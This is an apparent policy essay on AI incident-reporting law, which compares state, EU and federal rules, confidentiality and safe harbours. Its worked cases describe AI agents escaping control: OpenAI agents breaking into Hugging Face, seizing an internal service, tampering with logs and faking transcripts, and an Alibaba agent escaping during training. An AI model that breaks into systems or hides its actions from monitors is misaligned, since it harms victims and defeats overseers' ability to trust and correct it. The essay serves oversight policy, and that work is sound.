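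The EU's definition of a serious incident can include a single death if an AI system led to it, even indirectly. A teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot might therefore qualify. It would probably not qualify in California, where a death caused by a model must generally involve a loss of control over the model. The new state laws would not make the families' settlements with Character.AI any less secret.

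The penalties may also be too small to matter. In all three states they apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. If such a company thought the state had a one in five chance of discovering an unreported incident, its expected penalty would be $200,000, and a single lawsuit could cost far more. IRMI, which publishes guidance for insurers, notes that New York's law also gives victims no right to sue over a violation.

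### What the confidentiality clauses keep secret

A report to any of the three states must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" describing it. The states' reporting forms also include a question about whether the incident involved a model in use inside the company. The report does not have to include activity logs, an explanation of the cause or a description of the repair.

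All three states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. New York extends the exemption to copies its office passes to other agencies. Illinois also exempts the full reports and working papers of the independent safety audits it requires. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says Illinois was the first state to require such audits.

In return, each state must produce a yearly summary with "anonymized and aggregated" information. Pilots get much more from NASA's public database, where they can read what went wrong in individual cases. A state could satisfy its law by announcing that developers had reported three incidents, two of them during internal use, which would be of no use to an engineer. The summary may also arrive late. In Illinois, an incident from January 2027 might not appear until January 2029.

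Anonymity will be harder to protect than in aviation, because only a few companies train the largest models. NASA can hide one pilot among thousands of reports a month. If a state had three reports and described one as a break-in at a platform for sharing AI models, readers would know which company it meant. To protect anonymity, officials may have to leave out the useful details.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public disclosure on the ground that publishing them could endanger people or hamper the response to the incident. That is a sound reason to withhold a working attack method, or to wait until a victim has changed its passwords, but the exemption also covers reports that contain nothing dangerous, and it has no end date. California and Illinois are stricter about documents that developers publish themselves. If a company redacts part of its safety framework, it must describe and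 justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

The exemption may not encourage much candour either. It prevents journalists from getting the report from the state, but a plaintiff can still demand the company's own copy in discovery. A developer that fears lawsuits more than press coverage would still have reason to write as little as possible.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor had requested, recommended "public-facing information sharing" alongside a system for reporting harmful events. California's SB 53 repeats that recommendation in its opening findings.

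European reports are confidential too. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and information whose release could harm security or an investigation, and Article 55 extends this duty to incident reports. Officials could still publish lessons that reveal none of this information, but neither article requires them to.

A clause in the state laws could make the October federal practices binding on some developers. Each state may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" in place of its own reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. If a state accepted the October practices, a developer that chose this route would break state law if it then ignored them. New York would still receive copies of the developer's reports, but California might not.

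### The Hugging Face case under each rule

According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Nobody died or was injured, so only the deception clause could plausibly apply. OpenAI's agents had tampered with logs, which looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring. The clause excludes tests designed to produce deception, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. The deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether a break-in by some 700 agents meets that condition, and the developer decides first.

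New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, so their laws probably would not have required a report even if they had been in force. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met the threshold.

The deadlines would have made little difference to the public. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 19 July, so a 72-hour limit would have expired on 22 July and California's 15-day limit on 3 August. By then Hugging Face had announced the break-in and OpenAI had published its first statement. The New York and Illinois limits start when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and they could have mattered more if that point had come earlier. On 5 July OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. If that had counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 8 July, three days before the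 agents entered Hugging Face.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the break-in, although EU law may not have required it to. Fischer and Presta say that the break-in arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident, because it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. A regulator that can ask further questions is clearly useful here, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules require neither an outside investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

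The federal practices fit the case best. They define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. As Hoefer explains, the definition applies even if the event affects nobody outside the company, and the practices also cover near misses that create a foreseeable risk of such an incident. The agents' unauthorised messages and internet access in May might have qualified. A report at that time would have given the agencies more than a month's warning.

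OpenAI would first have had to recognise what it was seeing, and it could have ignored the practices without penalty. Under these practices, developers should also keep tamper-resistant logs and analyse the root cause, which would have helped METR's investigators with the faked transcripts. The definition excludes actions that an attacker directs, so EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that let an attacker steal data with a hidden instruction, would count as an ordinary cybersecurity matter.

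If OpenAI had joined SAFE, other members would have learned only what it chose to tell them. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers", so they could not have demanded more.

A criminal case would probably not have forced disclosure of the records. American hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta say it is unclear who is responsible when an AI system acts by itself.

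### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI recommends that lawmakers:

1. extend compulsory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever runs it;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
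6. test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports;
7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The incidents of 2026 strongly support the second recommendation, since nearly all of them happened during tests or training. The fifth also has strong support, because Anthropic could find four-month-old break-ins only by searching transcripts it had kept. Preserving everything would conflict with users' privacy, though, so the rules for keeping data may need to be stricter for tests than for customers' conversations.

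Tracing AI agents would make regulators less dependent on developers' own reports. If hacked organisations could tell whose agent had attacked them, regulators would have a second list of incidents to compare with the developer's. They could then estimate how many incidents the developer had missed or withheld, as with the bird strikes.

The seventh recommendation addresses what happens after a warning. Air France had not made the changes that British Airways recommended for Concorde, and AISI gave its agents open internet access days after OpenAI's announcement. The information existed in both cases, but nobody made sure that Air France or AISI acted on it.

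### Publishing every report

The best argument for full publication is that nobody knows in advance who will need a report. Anthropic searched its own logs because it read OpenAI's public statement. The FDA could not have known that a particular surgeon would look for other cases of jammed staplers. Publication also helps victims and voters hold companies accountable, since they can see which company failed and how quickly it responded.

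Laws that require companies to report incidents can produce many public records. California, for example, received far more reports of self-driving collisions than the AI Incident Database recorded. Companies still may not have reported every collision, and a collision is easier to notice than an AI agent briefly exceeding its permissions.

The main evidence for keeping incident reports confidential is the surge in reports after Denmark passed its confidentiality law. But that law also protected air traffic controllers from punishment, and it applied to individuals rather than companies. Researchers have not yet measured whether companies that are legally required to report do so less often when the reports are public.

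Publication can also fail because nobody notices. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores described how an agent called ROME escaped during training at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. A firewall caught it, and the team at first assumed it was an ordinary security problem. According to Flores, the developers mentioned the escape as an anecdote in a much longer research paper, and the media did not report it for months. A useful public system would need standard forms and a searchable index.

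### Confidential reports with published lessons

Accascina once misheard an air traffic controller's instruction to remain clear of restricted airspace as permission to enter it, because another radio call had blocked part of the message. The resulting report to NASA illustrates the case for confidential reporting, since other pilots can learn from the confusion without knowing whose mistake it was. Accascina proposes the same default for AI, "reports confidential, lessons public", with narrow exceptions that can be reviewed and that expire.

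This design has the best record of bringing in reports, and NASA's notice about the markings at Los Angeles airport shows that such reports can lead to repairs. The design does less for accountability, because the public cannot see who failed. A regulator that knows the names can still act, but outsiders have to trust it to do so.

The FDA's stapler reports show how the design fails if the agency does not publish the lessons. The American state laws are closer to the FDA's old programme than to NASA's, because they guarantee secrecy for the report but provide for only a summary. A law could correct this by requiring the agency to publish a de-identified account of each incident within a fixed time. The law should also cover near misses, which would give the agency more reports to learn from and make it harder to guess who filed them.

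### Sharing among companies only

Companies can share details with one another that would be dangerous to publish, such as the exact steps of an attack. If McGregor is right that companies cooperate more easily on security flaws, SAFE is more likely to work than a general exchange, because it concentrates on incidents involving such flaws.

Companies in an industry exchange would learn from it, but most of the other people who need the information would get none. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes University of Toronto research showing that publicly available models, running on local computers, could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The models' developers cannot observe what happens on those computers, and the people running the models are unlikely to belong to an exchange. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting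 to cover everyone who supplies or uses a model.

An exchange also does almost nothing for accountability, because its members would decide what counts as an incident and what the public may know, much as the two parties to a secret settlement do. Accascina compares it with the bodies that manage internet addresses. American organisations took charge of that work in 1998 but did not gain broader international legitimacy until 2016. Involving public institutions from the start would help, although Accascina does not want them to have access to confidential reports.

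### Independent investigation with a public report

METR's investigation corrected an early misunderstanding of the goals of OpenAI's agents. The settlement over Walter Huang's fatal Tesla crash kept relatively little secret because federal investigators had already published their findings. An investigation can therefore serve both learning and accountability, and a later settlement cannot make its published findings secret again.

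The main limitation of this kind of investigation is the effort it takes. METR's six-day visit to OpenAI concentrated on a single week of one incident. No government could do this for every near miss, so a body investigating AI incidents would have to choose serious or puzzling cases and use the ordinary reports to identify them.

The investigator also needs control over the scope and the final text, which METR did not have at OpenAI. None of the laws in the table requires this kind of investigation. The Illinois audits come closest, but an auditor checks whether a company met its obligations and does not have to explain why an agent escaped.

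Investigators may also face a difficulty particular to AI. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. The faked transcripts at OpenAI make this a practical problem, so an investigator would need logs that the model could not alter.

### How a company could avoid each design

| Design | By settling | By redacting | By classifying the event below the threshold |
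|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing every report | Not if the duty to report survives a settlement | Yes, unless someone checks the deletions | Yes |
| Confidential reports with published lessons | Same | Less reason to, but the agency may remove too much | Yes, though the company gains less |
| Sharing among companies | Yes, if the settlement forbids sharing | Yes | Yes, because no law requires a report |
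| Independent investigation | Not after it starts | Yes, if the company controls the text | Yes, and an investigation gives it a strong reason to |

Secrecy through settlement is the easiest of these to prevent. AI laws could make companies report injury claims to a regulator even if they settle them secretly, as Congress did for vehicle manufacturers after the Firestone deaths. The duty should begin before a victim sues, so that companies cannot escape it by settling early. Unlike ICSID's reforms, it should also cover more than formal decisions.

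Someone outside the company should check its redactions. NHTSA lets companies ask it to withhold the written account of a self-driving crash from the public, and that account is often the part another engineer would most want. A company should at least have to say what kind of information it removed and why.

Classification is the hardest problem, because a company that decides an event does not qualify for reporting may leave no record of that decision. Dutch auditors saw a similar danger in letting government organisations decide which of their own AI systems were high-risk. Sidhu and colleagues add that definitions often don't clearly separate near misses from incidents, or specify whether repeated failures count as one incident or several.

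A more factual trigger would leave less room for interpretation. For example, a rule could require a developer to report whenever its agent entered a computer system that the developer had no permission to use. That would have covered the break-ins at Hugging Face, in Australia and in Anthropic's and Google's tests. It would have missed the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so lawmakers would need several such triggers. They would also need inspectors to check some logs, because companies could otherwise stay silent.

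The trigger for disclosure should not depend only on how much computing power a developer used. A small model with access to a hospital's records could do more damage than a large one used only to write poems. Bommasani and colleagues accept that computing thresholds are imperfect but necessary, and recommend updating or replacing them as technology changes. Matias and Zhang prefer criteria such as how independently a system acts, what tools it has and where people use it.

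### Safe harbours

The state laws add to the legal risk of writing a candid report. They punish large developers for failing to report and for not following their own published safety frameworks. A developer that reports an escape and admits that its staff ignored the framework has therefore documented its own violation. In Illinois, it must send the report directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for the penalty. The FAA made a similar mistake when it first asked pilots to confess to the agency that punished them.

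A safe harbour could remove this problem by sparing a company the penalty for breaches that it reports promptly and fully. Matias and Zhang say that New York's law gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting. They would also reduce that incentive by making reports cheaper to file. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, told Bloomberg Government that reporting can lower legal risk, because a company that took part and fixed its faults would have evidence that it had acted reasonably. That may be true of a well-run company, but it is little reassurance to one whose report shows that it ignored an alarm.

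The main objection to safe harbours is that they would shield negligence. A company could run dangerous tests, report the results and escape the consequences. Flores doubted that lawmakers or voters would accept such an offer after the escapes of 2026. Flores also noted that air traffic controllers can see planes without anyone's report. In AI, the developer often holds the only evidence, so immunity might be necessary to learn anything at all, but the public would have little way to check whether the company had told the whole truth.

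The limits on aviation's safe harbour, such as its exclusion of accidents and crimes, answer part of this objection. A similar rule for AI could waive the regulator's penalty when a developer promptly reports an unintended escape. It could exclude cases of recklessness, concealment or serious harm, and leave victims free to sue. It could also stop the state from using the report as evidence but let prosecutors and regulators prove the same facts from logs. Nobody has tested such a rule on AI developers, so GovAI is right to recommend a pilot.

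Engineers need separate protection from their employers. California protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. It does not protect reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. Late amendments removed the protection for contractors, although outside firms run some of the tests in which agents escape.

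### The risk of useless paperwork

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, warned in Bloomberg Government's article that broad disclosure rules can burden companies and "not produce information that's all that useful". He wanted reporting to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. He also warned that reporting could lead to litigation.

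Extending the earlier worked example, again with invented figures, shows when he would be right. Suppose AI agents exceed their limits 100 times a year. A report of one such event is worth 9 to other developers if it is public and 5 if it is confidential, and the effort of writing and reading it subtracts 2 either way. A law that requires public reports of only the two worst events yields 2 × (9 − 2) = 14. A confidential system that covers all 100 events and receives reports of half of them yields 50 × (5 − 2) = 150. In this case, which events trigger a report matters far more than whether the reports are public.

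But if only 10 of those 50 reports contain a lesson, the broad system yields 10 × 5 − 50 × 2 = −50, which is worse than having no law. The DSA database, with its billions of nearly uninformative entries, shows that this can happen.

Requiring a short first report, and a longer one only for selected cases, would limit the burden of reporting. The Future Society suggests compulsory reports for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary ones for near misses. That would reduce paperwork, but reporting an incident like the Hugging Face break-in might remain voluntary. Common standards would help more. Matias and Zhang argue that transparency will be unreliable without standards for reports and for the analysis that follows. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 people,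 lists sharing incident information among the areas for future work.

Good statistics might also help careful companies. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that without such statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible.

### Security reasons for delay

Attackers could use a detailed report before the developer or its customers have fixed the flaw. That risk justifies delaying the release of technical details, sometimes for a long time, but it doesn't justify the kind of delay Australian agencies faced before OpenAI warned them.

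Secrecy also protects less than companies may think. Ben Colman, who runs a deepfake detection company, told Bloomberg Government that when organisations hide a breach, only the hackers know about it. That is true of an outside attack, but when a developer's own agent has found a new method, criminals may not know it yet, so the case for delaying disclosure is stronger.

A law could allow for both situations by setting different deadlines for different readers. The victim would be told at once and the regulator within days. Other developers could receive a warning that left out the method. OpenAI's first statement left it out and prompted Anthropic's search. The full report would follow on a fixed date unless the regulator gave written reasons for extending the delay.
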